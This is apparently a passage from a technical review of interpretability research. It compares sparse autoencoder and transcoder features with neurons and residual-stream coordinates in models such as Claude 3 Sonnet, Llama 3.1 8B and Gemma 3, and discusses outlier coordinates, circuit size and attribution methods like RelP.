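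They then replaced the usual score with one based on ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(w, x), where a is a learned exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the usual score, and an exponent of 0 removes the effect of the norm. When all features shared one exponent, its learned value was about 0.26. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

The new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones (both explained 77% of the variance), but they learned different features. In eight classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, the new SAE's best single feature was right 81% of the time, compared with 67% for the ordinary SAE's. Of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 working features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of those unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. On those tokens, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions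 were 9.5 times as long as the real vectors.

Naihin and Stambler conclude that most features in ordinary SAEs detect norm instead of content. This conclusion may be too strong, because a language model judged about 20% of the features in each kind of SAE interpretable, so the unmatched features may carry information that the eight tasks don't test. The ordinary SAE also detected sentiment better, and the new score lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm.

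These results don't show that the unmatched features lie along outlier coordinates. If one coordinate accounts for most of a token's norm, a feature needs only a small weight on it to score highly, as in the example with the value of 1,000. Outliers can therefore influence much of a dictionary without aligning its features with the axes.

Outlier coordinates can also make an SAE look better than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the first principal component. The SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training and added it back afterwards, the unexplained share fell by about a third.

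### A few special coordinates and a generally aligned dictionary

Outlier coordinates show that the residual stream's axes aren't arbitrary in practice, but only a small share of coordinates are outliers. In Elhage and colleagues' model, layers typically had up to 60 outliers among 1,280 coordinates. Even if each of the 60 had its own perfectly aligned feature, those features would make up only 1.2% of a dictionary four times as wide as the stream.

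The other coordinates could still differ from arbitrary directions, though less obviously. De Varda and colleagues tested for this in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate in one model with the coordinate in another that responded most similarly to a set of sentences, then measured how well the pairs agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's axes. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 comparisons. They had excluded tokens with extreme norms, so massive activations probably don't explain it. In separately trained Pythia models, the difference was close to zero before training and grew during training.

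De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did much better than the original coordinates. Training therefore seems to give many coordinates a slight preference for particular content, which agrees with the early Pythia result that coordinates were easier to explain than random directions. But most of the structure that the models share lies in other directions. Inspecting the residual stream one coordinate at a time may reveal the outliers, but will miss most of what an SAE can find.

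## Claude 3 Sonnet: residual-stream features compared with neurons

Every MLP layer in a transformer writes into the residual stream, so an SAE trained on the residual stream might only rediscover neurons. A feature that points along a neuron's write direction could have the same activations as the neuron, and those activations can be read without training an SAE.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested for this in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, so training on it takes less compute. They also suspected that large models build many features from neurons in several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. The stream sums the contributions from those layers, while an SAE on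 one MLP layer would receive only part of them.

A feature in the middle of the residual stream could therefore come from a neuron in any earlier layer, so the researchers had to search all of those layers.

### The best-matching neuron

"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared features with neurons using the smallest of its three SAEs, which had 1,048,576 features, about 2% of them dead. For a random subset of these features, it computed the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and that of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The paper also examined what the best-matching neurons respond to for a random set of features, and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the features and those neurons.

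If the SAE had mostly relearned neurons, the correlations should have been much higher. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in a separately trained model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the typical neuron-matching transcoder feature fires on only a third of its neuron's tokens, and even a feature like that can have an on/off correlation of up to 0.58 with that neuron.

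Templeton and colleagues also report that feature activations are not strongly correlated with any residual-stream coordinate, but they give no figures for this result. For the neuron search, they don't state how many features or tokens they used, or how the correlations are distributed above and below 0.3.

### Interpretability of features and neurons

The researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. Most of the neurons fired in several unrelated contexts.

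Templeton and colleagues then scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons with Bricken and colleagues' automated method, this time using Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model. Features scored significantly higher on average. In another test, Opus rated how well a unit's explanation fitted the text on which the unit fired, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Features again scored higher than neurons, which in this test came from the layer just before the SAE.

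Features can be unspecific too, especially when they fire weakly. Robert Huben, a co-author of the Pythia-70M paper, points out in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024) that the study's best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, usually fires on text that Opus rated irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific but argue that strong ones matter most for the model's behaviour.

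### Is 0.3 a low correlation?

Huben also disputed the claim that features have no strongly correlated neuron. He simulated the search with random activations, and the best correlation never reached 0.02. He concluded that the features correlate with neurons far more than expected by chance, even if the correlations are not strong in absolute terms.

Anthropic has not published Sonnet's dimensions, so Huben guessed the size of the search at about 100,000 tokens and 240,000 neurons. The neuron count should be 2.3 million, since he multiplies 12,000 coordinates by 48 layers by 4 neurons per coordinate. Correcting it raises the chance level only from about 0.016 to 0.017, because the chance level grows very slowly with the number of neurons.

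The rarity of SAE features matters more. Fewer than 300 of the roughly one million live features are active on an average token, so the average feature fires on less than 0.03% of tokens, or about 30 in 100,000. If neurons fired equally rarely, the best match among 240,000 unrelated neurons would share about two of those 30 tokens with the feature, giving a correlation of 0.07. A correlation of 0.3 would require nine shared tokens, which would essentially never happen by chance.

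Huben is therefore right about the features above 0.3. They make up 18% of the sample, which would be about 185,000 features across the whole dictionary. His description of the correlations as often near 0.3 is less well supported, because Templeton and colleagues give only an upper limit on the best correlations of the other 82%, which might be 0.25 or 0.05.

Huben asked whether any simple random process could produce a correlation of 0.3 without giving a lot of weight to individual neurons, and at least two can.

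The first is nested firing. In the earlier example, a feature had a correlation of 0.31 with a neuron although it accounted for only a tenth of the neuron's firing. The feature might fire only on San Francisco landmarks, while the neuron fires on those and nine other subjects. If the neuron fires more strongly on the other subjects, its top examples might include no landmarks, which would fit with the researchers seeing no resemblance.

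In the second, a feature is spread over many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each carry a weak copy of the same signal, mixed with independent noise from everything else they respond to, so that each has a correlation of 0.3 with the signal. Averaging all 100 cancels most of the noise and raises the correlation to 0.95. A feature that tracks this average needs only 1% of its weight on each neuron. Cross-layer superposition could produce something like this if the 100 neurons were in different layers.

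Chance can't explain the 18% of features above 0.3, but the SAE can't simply have learned one neuron per feature either, because then far fewer than 82% would fall at or below 0.3. Some of the 18% may still be close copies of neurons. A commenter on Huben's post noted that some neurons respond to only one thing, and that an SAE ought to find those. Counting the close copies would require the distribution above 0.3.

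Whether a feature reaches the 0.3 cut-off also depends on how rarely it fires. A feature that fires on 0.03% of tokens, all within the 1% on which a neuron fires, has an on/off correlation of only about 0.17 with that neuron. Many features below the cut-off may therefore fire only when a particular neuron does, just as some features above it do.

### Features for outlier coordinates

The same commenter was sure that Templeton and colleagues had found features strongly correlated with outlier coordinates, unless Anthropic trains its models in a way that avoids such coordinates. Huben agreed that this would make sense if Sonnet has outlier coordinates. Anthropic has not said whether Sonnet has them.

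But an outlier coordinate doesn't always need a feature. Simon and colleagues distinguish coordinates that are large on every token from those that are large on only a few. If a coordinate is large but nearly constant, the SAE's offset b can match its average value, and the features only have to reconstruct the small remaining variation.

A coordinate that varies a lot between tokens is a better candidate. The SAE has to reconstruct that variation, and it may do so with pairs of features that point in opposite directions, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes. If the coordinate's values were Gaussian and one feature handled the positive half and another the negative half, each feature's correlation with the coordinate would be about 0.86 in absolute value.

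Templeton and colleagues could easily have missed features that match outlier coordinates if they checked only a random subset of features, as they did for neurons. If 100 of the million features matched outlier coordinates, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including even one. The commenter's suggestion and the published sentence could therefore both be correct.

### Why correlation doesn't settle direction

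A low correlation with every coordinate is also weak evidence about a feature's direction, because a rare feature can lie exactly on a coordinate's axis and still account for little of that coordinate's variation. If such a feature fires on 0.03% of tokens and adds 10 to the coordinate each time, and the coordinate otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two is only 0.17.

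Conversely, a feature's activations can correlate with a neuron's even when their directions differ. For example, an early neuron might fire on French text, and a neuron in a later layer might read its output and write "French" in a different direction. A feature along the later neuron's write direction would then correlate almost perfectly with the early neuron, even if the two neurons' write directions were perpendicular. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves more generally that, for pairs of SAE features, decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when the SAEs reconstruct everything exactly.

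Templeton and colleagues don't report the cosine between each feature's decoder direction and each neuron's write direction. Computing these cosines requires only the weights. With Huben's guess of 12,000 coordinates and the corrected count of 2.3 million neurons, a random direction's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.05.

They also tested neurons only one at a time, which could miss a feature formed from several. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, gives the direction that a group of neurons writes together as the sum of their write directions, each multiplied by the neuron's weight in the group. In the toy block, neurons A and B write along (1, 1) and (2, −1), so with equal weights they jointly write (3, 0). A feature along (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with A and 0.89 with B, but 1 with the pair. A match is meaningful only if the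 group is small, because a large enough set of neurons can be combined to write in any direction.

Even a high cosine wouldn't show that a neuron activates the feature, since the encoder may read a different direction. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) measures the effect of a whole MLP layer more directly. It subtracts the layer's output m from the residual stream x, runs the SAE encoder on both versions and takes the difference in the feature's activation:

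change = f(x) − f(x − m)

Replacing m with the output of one neuron would show how much of the feature's activation depends directly on that neuron, but it would leave out the neuron's effects through later layers.

### Later residual-stream measurements

No later study appears to have repeated the Sonnet comparison using write directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with write directions, but they list the connection between residual-stream SAE features and neurons among the questions they did not study.

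Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists coordinate weights for individual features. For a GPT-2 small feature that fires on links to academic papers, the largest weight listed for any of the 768 coordinates is 0.5% of the feature's total absolute weight, about what one would expect from a random direction. The figure is 0.7% for a feature that fires on the first occurrence of certain phrases, and 0.8% for one that fires on file paths and settings. None of these features is close to a coordinate axis, but three features from one SAE are far too few to describe the SAE's whole dictionary.

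The academic-links feature also shows that coordinates can rank differently by their correlation with a feature than by their weight in its direction. The coordinate that correlates best with this feature, at 0.09, is not among the three with the largest listed weights.

De Varda and colleagues provide broader evidence, although they compared coordinates with known properties of language instead of SAE features. The properties included whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a word is pleasant and how strongly people associate it with each of the senses. They matched coordinates to these properties the same way they had matched coordinates between models. Averaged over 12 models, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.05 higher than after a random rotation, depending on the type of property. But a rotation trained to line the axes up with the properties did much better in every model,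 and a single rotation could work for all 16 tasks at once.

They suggest that the coordinates' slight advantage may come from MLP neurons. Adam adjusts each down-projection weight separately, so a coordinate might receive most of its input from a few neurons and respond to the same things. They have not tested this. If it is correct, some of the alignment between features and residual-stream coordinates would be an indirect effect of alignment with neurons.

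## Llama 3.1 8B: circuits built from neurons and from SAE features

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, uses for a particular behaviour. A feature's correlation with individual neurons doesn't show this, and neither does how easy the feature is to interpret. They counted how many neurons they had to leave working for the model to keep the behaviour, then did the same for coordinates and SAE features. The model should need only a few neurons if the features behind the behaviour lie close to neuron axes, but thousands if each feature is spread over thousands of neurons.

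### Circuits and how to score them

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or SAE features, and its edges are the effects of one node on another. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

The behaviour is subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The test comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and has four templates:

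| Template | Text to continue | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each text has a counterpart in which the subject changes number, such as "The parent" for "The parents", which makes the other verb correct. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. They measured the behaviour by m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.

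They tested each circuit with mean ablation, which fixes every unit outside the circuit at its average value over a set of sentences. A fixed unit can't pass on anything about the current subject. Two measures then compare the circuit with the full model and with a model in which all the units are fixed:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with all units fixed) / (m of the full model − m with all units fixed)

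completeness = (m with only the circuit fixed − m with all units fixed) / (m of the full model − m with all units fixed)

Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with all units fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If fixing only the circuit gives 1.4, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness detects backup mechanisms because, if other units can do the same job, fixing the circuit changes m little and completeness stays high.

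### Two sides of the down-projection

Arora and colleagues built circuits from the standard axes of the MLP activations, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. They also built circuits from SAE features for all of these except the MLP activations. The SAEs came from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which released SAEs for every layer and sublayer of the model. Arora and colleagues used the narrower ones, which have about 32,000 features each, eight times the number of standard axes.

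Circuits of neurons turned out about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates.

This is the most direct contrast so far between a location with privileged axes, the MLP neurons, and one without, the MLP output. Only the down-projection separates them. Because it is linear, fixing every neuron at its average has exactly the same effect as fixing every output coordinate at its average. Both kinds of circuit therefore range between the same fully ablated model and the same intact one, and differ only in the axes along which the researchers ablate.

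The choice of axes can greatly affect the size of a circuit. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and writes to 4,096 coordinates. Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, its write direction looks random, and later layers read the signal along that same direction. A circuit of neurons needs one node to keep the whole signal. A circuit of coordinates needs about 500 nodes to keep half of it and about 1,300 to keep 80%, even if it takes the most useful coordinates first. The gap narrows as more neurons take part, because several neurons in a layer can share the same coordinates, but a factor of 100 isn't surprising.

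The same reasoning applies to residual-stream coordinates, which also did worse than neurons. When Arora and colleagues chose the nodes without using the partner sentences, circuits built from neurons were still considerably smaller than those built from coordinates. This comparison is less even, however, because fixing MLP neurons leaves the token embeddings and attention layers working, so some information about the subject can still reach the verb. Fixing residual-stream coordinates interferes with everything one layer passes to the next, so a residual-stream circuit has to preserve more information.

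The most influential neurons were spread throughout the model's layers, while the most influential MLP-output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers and those in the residual stream tended to be in later layers. A small circuit of coordinates would therefore mostly cover the last steps, in which the model favours one verb over the other, and leave out much of how it determines whether the subject is singular or plural.

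### Choosing which neurons to keep

The size of a circuit depends on how well researchers choose its nodes. Activation patching measures a node's effect exactly. Researchers give the node the value it has in the partner sentence, run the model and record the change in m. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token, so patching each one would take far too many runs.

The quickest estimate multiplies the change in the node's value by the gradient, the rate at which m responds to a very small change in that value. This goes wrong when the rate isn't constant. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 in the original sentence and 0 in its partner, and m stays flat until the value passes 2, then rises by 3 for every further unit. The neuron's true effect is 6, but the gradient at 4 is 3, so the estimate is 4 × 3 = 12.

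Integrated gradients, the method behind the 100-fold result, corrects for this by averaging:

1. Start with the neuron's value in the partner sentence.
2. Move to its value in the original sentence in equal steps, ten in this study.
3. Compute the gradient at each step.
4. Multiply the average gradient by the total change in value.

In the example, half the gradients are 0 and half are 3, so the average is 1.5 and the estimate is 6, which is correct. But every step requires its own backward pass, and the average of a few steps can still be imprecise in a deep network. With this method, circuits built from neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits built from SAE features.

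Arora and colleagues then switched to relevance patching, or RelP, which needs only one backward pass. They developed it at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and adopted the latter group's name for it. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all the values.
2. Treat the model as linear around that sentence, by holding constant the factor that each nonlinearity applied, the divisor in each normalization and the shares of attention.
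3. Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, halve the gradient that passes through the product.
4. Run one backward pass from m, and multiply the resulting coefficient for each node by the change in the node's value between the two sentences.

The second step avoids misleading gradients. Llama's neurons use a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. At an input of −1.28, the factor is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, so the ordinary gradient is zero and would give no credit to anything that produced the input. If the factor is held at 0.22, the credit is 0.22 × (−1.28) = −0.28, the whole output.

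The halving prevents double counting. If a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 4, its value is 12. Multiplying each of the two numbers by its own gradient also gives 12, for a total of 24, so halving brings the total back to 12.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and the quickest estimate with exact patching of the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, using 100 prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. The correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for the quickest estimate and 0.956 for RelP.

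With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement test. That is fewer than one in 10,000 of the more than two million neuron nodes in a five-token sentence. Neurons now matched the SAE features of the MLP output. RelP also improved the circuits made of MLP-output and residual-stream coordinates, but it only slightly improved circuits made of MLP-output SAE features and didn't improve those made of residual-stream SAE features. The linear approximation can't have inflated these scores, because it is used only to choose the nodes, and the final test runs the original model.

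Removing all but 200 nodes across 32 layers and several tokens would destroy a feature with equal weight on thousands of neurons. So this model must represent grammatical number mostly with small sets of neurons, even if it doesn't represent many other features that way.

### The earlier "neuron" baseline

The result reverses an earlier one from Pythia-70M, where Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 SAE features explained most of the model's agreement behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. But they counted any direction along an axis as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their SAEs were trained on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the "neurons" in this comparison were coordinates of those activations.

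Their finding that crowdworkers rated features as more interpretable than neurons has the same limitation. It is evidence about coordinates, but only weak evidence about the units inside the MLP layer.

A better way of choosing nodes doesn't solve the problem by itself. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the Pythia-70M test with RelP and the same SAEs. RelP found better neuron circuits than integrated gradients did, but explaining half the behaviour, in the earlier sense, still took about 1,500 neurons, while about 100 features explained most of it. Pythia-70M is much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so the two studies differ in more than the location. But the comparison within Llama changed only the location, and it supports the same conclusion.

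### Replications in other models

Arora and colleagues repeated the test on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits built from neurons were again about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP-output coordinates, and nearly as small as those built from SAE features. Widening the SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference to the size of their circuits. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with the narrower SAEs.

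An independent study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), found an even smaller set of neurons. It traced subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase in Pythia-1B to a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries the signal to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there raise or lower the probability of the matching verb. Ablating the circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to its value on that sentence.

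These figures are close to the 83% and 88% obtained with the same head and all the neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand and don't present the circuit as the model's complete mechanism. A second attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers may help explain why neurons form such small circuits in recent models. Pythia's layers aren't gated, so gating can't be necessary, at least for agreement. Training seems to matter more. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but many neurons carried the signal at first, and their number fell for a long time afterwards. The same happened in most of ten smaller Pythia models that started from different random seeds.

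In the residual stream, Yao and colleagues found that a single direction could carry the subject's number. They had to learn this direction from labelled examples, and it changed from layer to layer as the MLP layers added more information. They found another such direction inside the attention head, and it had about as much effect on agreement as all 256 dimensions of the head's output together. A researcher could follow grammatical number through the MLP layers as a short list of neurons, but would need a learned direction to follow it between those layers.

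### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement requires little more than one fact about the subject, so Arora and colleagues also tried a question with an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced how another model answers this question using cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to several later ones.

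In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP identified 257 neurons with a noticeable effect on the answer. The researchers selected 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the steps found with transcoders: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the values of each group by a chosen factor, which could be negative. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

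One neuron in layer 23 takes negative values at the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Rescaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 similar questions tested.

These interventions show that single neurons can have specific effects on a chain of reasoning. But the six groups contain only 9% of the neurons that RelP selected, so the rest of the circuit may not have such specific effects.

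### Small circuits with unreadable neurons

A neuron can be important for agreement and still respond to unrelated things in other text. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a 500-node circuit for the prepositional-phrase template. Some were easy to connect with the task, such as one in layer 17 that takes positive values on plural nouns in several languages. But the highest-scoring neuron, in layer 30, is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

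Other neurons were harder to interpret. Another neuron in layer 30 is positive at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. For one of the neurons that matter at the subject, the automatic descriptions link positive values to chemical production and negative values to French words such as "pourrait" ("could"). An SAE might split such a neuron into several features that each make sense, even if the resulting circuit has no fewer nodes.

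The connections are even harder to interpret, because Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness when starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and propose grouping neurons automatically and writing better descriptions of them.

### Would a different SAE do better?

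None of the SAEs in the comparison takes the MLP activations, where the neurons are, as input. The results therefore show that neurons match the SAE features of the MLP output, but not that they match every dictionary one could learn. An SAE trained on the MLP activations could learn useful combinations of neurons, so its best circuit might be smaller. Nobody has reported testing such an SAE on the agreement benchmark.

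In another respect, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because Arora and colleagues let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single node. That node can hold all 4,096 coordinates of whatever the SAE missed, whereas neurons leave no such error. Marks and colleagues, who introduced error nodes, note that they can't be compared fairly with neurons. In Pythia-70M, their feature circuits broke down without the error nodes for the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that pruned neurons replaced MLP layers more faithfully than transcoders did, although the transcoders were better at picking out fine-grained concepts.

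### Beyond the templates

The agreement sentences are also unusually uniform. In each template, the subject is always at the same position, and the answer depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. This makes it easy to average each neuron's score over 300 pairs and find a small set of neurons that works for all the pairs. The version of the test without partner sentences only partly addresses this objection because it uses the same templates.

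Yao and colleagues also tested their 18 neurons and one head on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. Ablating the circuit removed 73% of the preference for the correct verb, and swapping in values from the partner sentence moved the preference 82% of the way. The circuit also worked across relative clauses but failed when the researchers added an adverb before the verb. The result therefore extends beyond one template, but it still concerns a single rule of English grammar.

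In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied more varied tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying the person who receives an object, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, usually by taking the highest-scoring 10% of neurons. They then defined a task's circuit as the neurons that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

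Few neurons recurred across examples, and the task circuit covered only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit with integrated gradients and 4.5% with RelP. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, coverage was 88.6% and 78.4%, respectively.

The low percentages are compatible with a 200-neuron circuit for agreement. In these models, each example's circuit contains 10% of the neurons, or at least 22,900, so even if the same 200 neurons produced the behavior in every example, they would make up less than 1% of each circuit. But neurons also recurred much less than heads and layers did when Li and Subramani took only the top 1%. For many tasks, a neuron that matters for one example often seems to be unimportant for the next.

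The neurons that recurred were fairly specific to their task. With neurons selected by integrated gradients, ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. For whole heads and layers, the differences were only 0.7 and 5.4 points. One exception was identifying the recipient, where ablating the shared neurons did not reduce accuracy.

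Which neurons a circuit includes depends heavily on the method used. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons in at least one of the two methods' circuits were in both. A list of 200 neurons that reproduces a behaviour may therefore be one of several that do so.

Li and Subramani also compared neurons with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using one SAE on the residual stream after each layer. The two kinds of circuit were about equally specific, and ablating them did similar damage. Recurring features made up 17.3% of an example's circuit on average, against 9.4% for recurring neurons, but most of that difference came from addition. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

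The difference in circuit size comes largely from how Li and Subramani set the size, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears against the claim that neurons form circuits as small as SAE features do. For neurons, they took 10% of all 239,616 in the model. For features, they took 10% of those whose activation differed between an example and its altered version, a pool of 10,700 to 31,100 features, which is 8 to 22 times smaller. The result shows that 226 features can matter as much as 2,242 neurons, but not whether 226 well-chosen neurons would have done as well. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, varied the size of both kinds of circuit and compared how well they worked.

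A circuit shared across examples can miss features that matter in individual ones. In the recipient task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but when Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top features, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. Agreement has only two possible answers, singular and plural, so the same few neurons can serve every sentence. A task with hundreds of possible answers may need different neurons for each, and a search for neurons that matter on average would then miss most of them.

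## Transcoder features that match single neurons

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neurons were about as small as circuits built from SAE features, which would make sense if many learned features were close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski came across such copies while comparing an attribution graph of transcoder features with one of neurons. An attribution graph shows how the units active on a prompt influence one another and the prediction. Many of the features had a neuron counterpart with similar top examples, connections and promoted tokens.

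They then looked for the same match in the weights of 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

### The two input directions of a gated neuron

A transcoder feature reads from the stream along one encoder direction. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so it isn't obvious what to compare the encoder with. The neuron's value is σ(g) × u, where g (the gate) and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input. The function σ is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large, so for strong activations

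value ≈ g × u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²].

When a neuron is strongly active, g is nearly always positive. The neuron's value is large and positive if g + u is large, and large and negative if g − u is large. Both g + u and g − u are single weighted sums of the input. For example, if the gate weights are (1, 0) and the other weights are (0, 1), the input (3, 3) gives a value of about 9, and (3, −3) gives about −9. Large positive values therefore indicate the direction (1, 1), and large negative values indicate (1, −1). In real models, the two directions are also nearly perpendicular, and strong values of both signs are about equally common.

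This works best when g and u are similar in size. The input g = 9, u = 1 also gives an output of 9, but there the neuron is nine times as sensitive to u as to g, so neither direction describes it well. In a sample of 300 Gemma neurons, the directions the neurons responded to, averaged over strong activations, roughly matched the predicted ones.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder direction has a cosine similarity above a cut-off with one of a neuron's two input directions, and its decoder direction meets the same cut-off with that neuron's write direction. In most of the transcoders, features that match on both sides form a tight cluster, separate from the rest. The position of the gap varies between transcoders, from 0.6 to 0.9, and Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly use cut-offs of 0.6 or 0.7.

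The encoder condition matters a great deal. In Gemma 3 4B, they sampled features whose decoders closely matched a neuron (a cosine of at least 0.8) but whose encoders matched it to varying degrees. They then tested how well the neuron's value predicted whether the feature fired:

| Encoder cosine | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 0.998 |

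A feature can therefore write almost exactly what a neuron writes and still fire on different tokens. The table also suggests that 0.6 is a lenient cut-off, because features just above it may not follow their neuron closely.

### How common neuron features are

The following figures come from one layer about two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, with a cut-off of 0.6. Each transcoder has 262,144 features. The second column gives the share of the dictionary that neuron features would make up if every neuron had exactly one feature for each sign.

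| Model | One feature per neuron and sign | Actual share of dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.7% | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4% | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Much of the rise in dictionary share occurs because larger models have more neurons to match while the dictionary stays the same size. The 27B figure is well above what this explains. That model has more than twice as many neuron features as combinations of neuron and sign, so some neurons must have several matching features. With a cut-off of 0.7, the shares averaged over the second half of each model are 3.6%, 7.2%, 10.7% and 17.7%, which is much closer to one feature per neuron and sign.

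Neuron features make up a larger share of activations than of features because they fire more often. In the 4B transcoder, about 23,000 neuron features produce 63.8% of the firings, and about 152,000 other features that ever fire produce the rest. The average neuron feature therefore fires about 12 times as often as the average other feature. Most features in the dictionary rarely fire and don't match a neuron, but most of the features active on a typical token do match one.

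In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations from neuron features rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% around the middle of the model, but this pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Two thirds of the way through, neuron features account for more than half of activations in 10 of the 13 transcoders. With the stricter cut-off and shares averaged over the whole second half, the count falls to 7 of 13, and the shares range from 14% to 59%. First-half averages range from 10% to 46%, and in Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B they are higher than the second-half averages.

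The share of activations that comes from neuron features also depends on how the transcoder enforces sparsity. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of its most active features on each token, while a JumpReLU transcoder gives each feature its own threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained both kinds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the same layer as in the table. With about 262,000 features and a cut-off of 0.7, neuron features accounted for about 20% of activations in the TopK transcoder and about 47% in the JumpReLU one. So although neuron features account for over half of activations in many of the released transcoders, that share isn't a fixed property of the layer.

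Neuron features are also common among the features that matter for a prediction. In attribution graphs for nine transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, except in Llama 3.2 1B, where they made up about 38%. For Gemma 3 4B, the share stayed between 56% and 61% whether the graph kept 10 or 100 features per token. In the first third of the layers, it never exceeded 33%.

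### Recurrence across training runs

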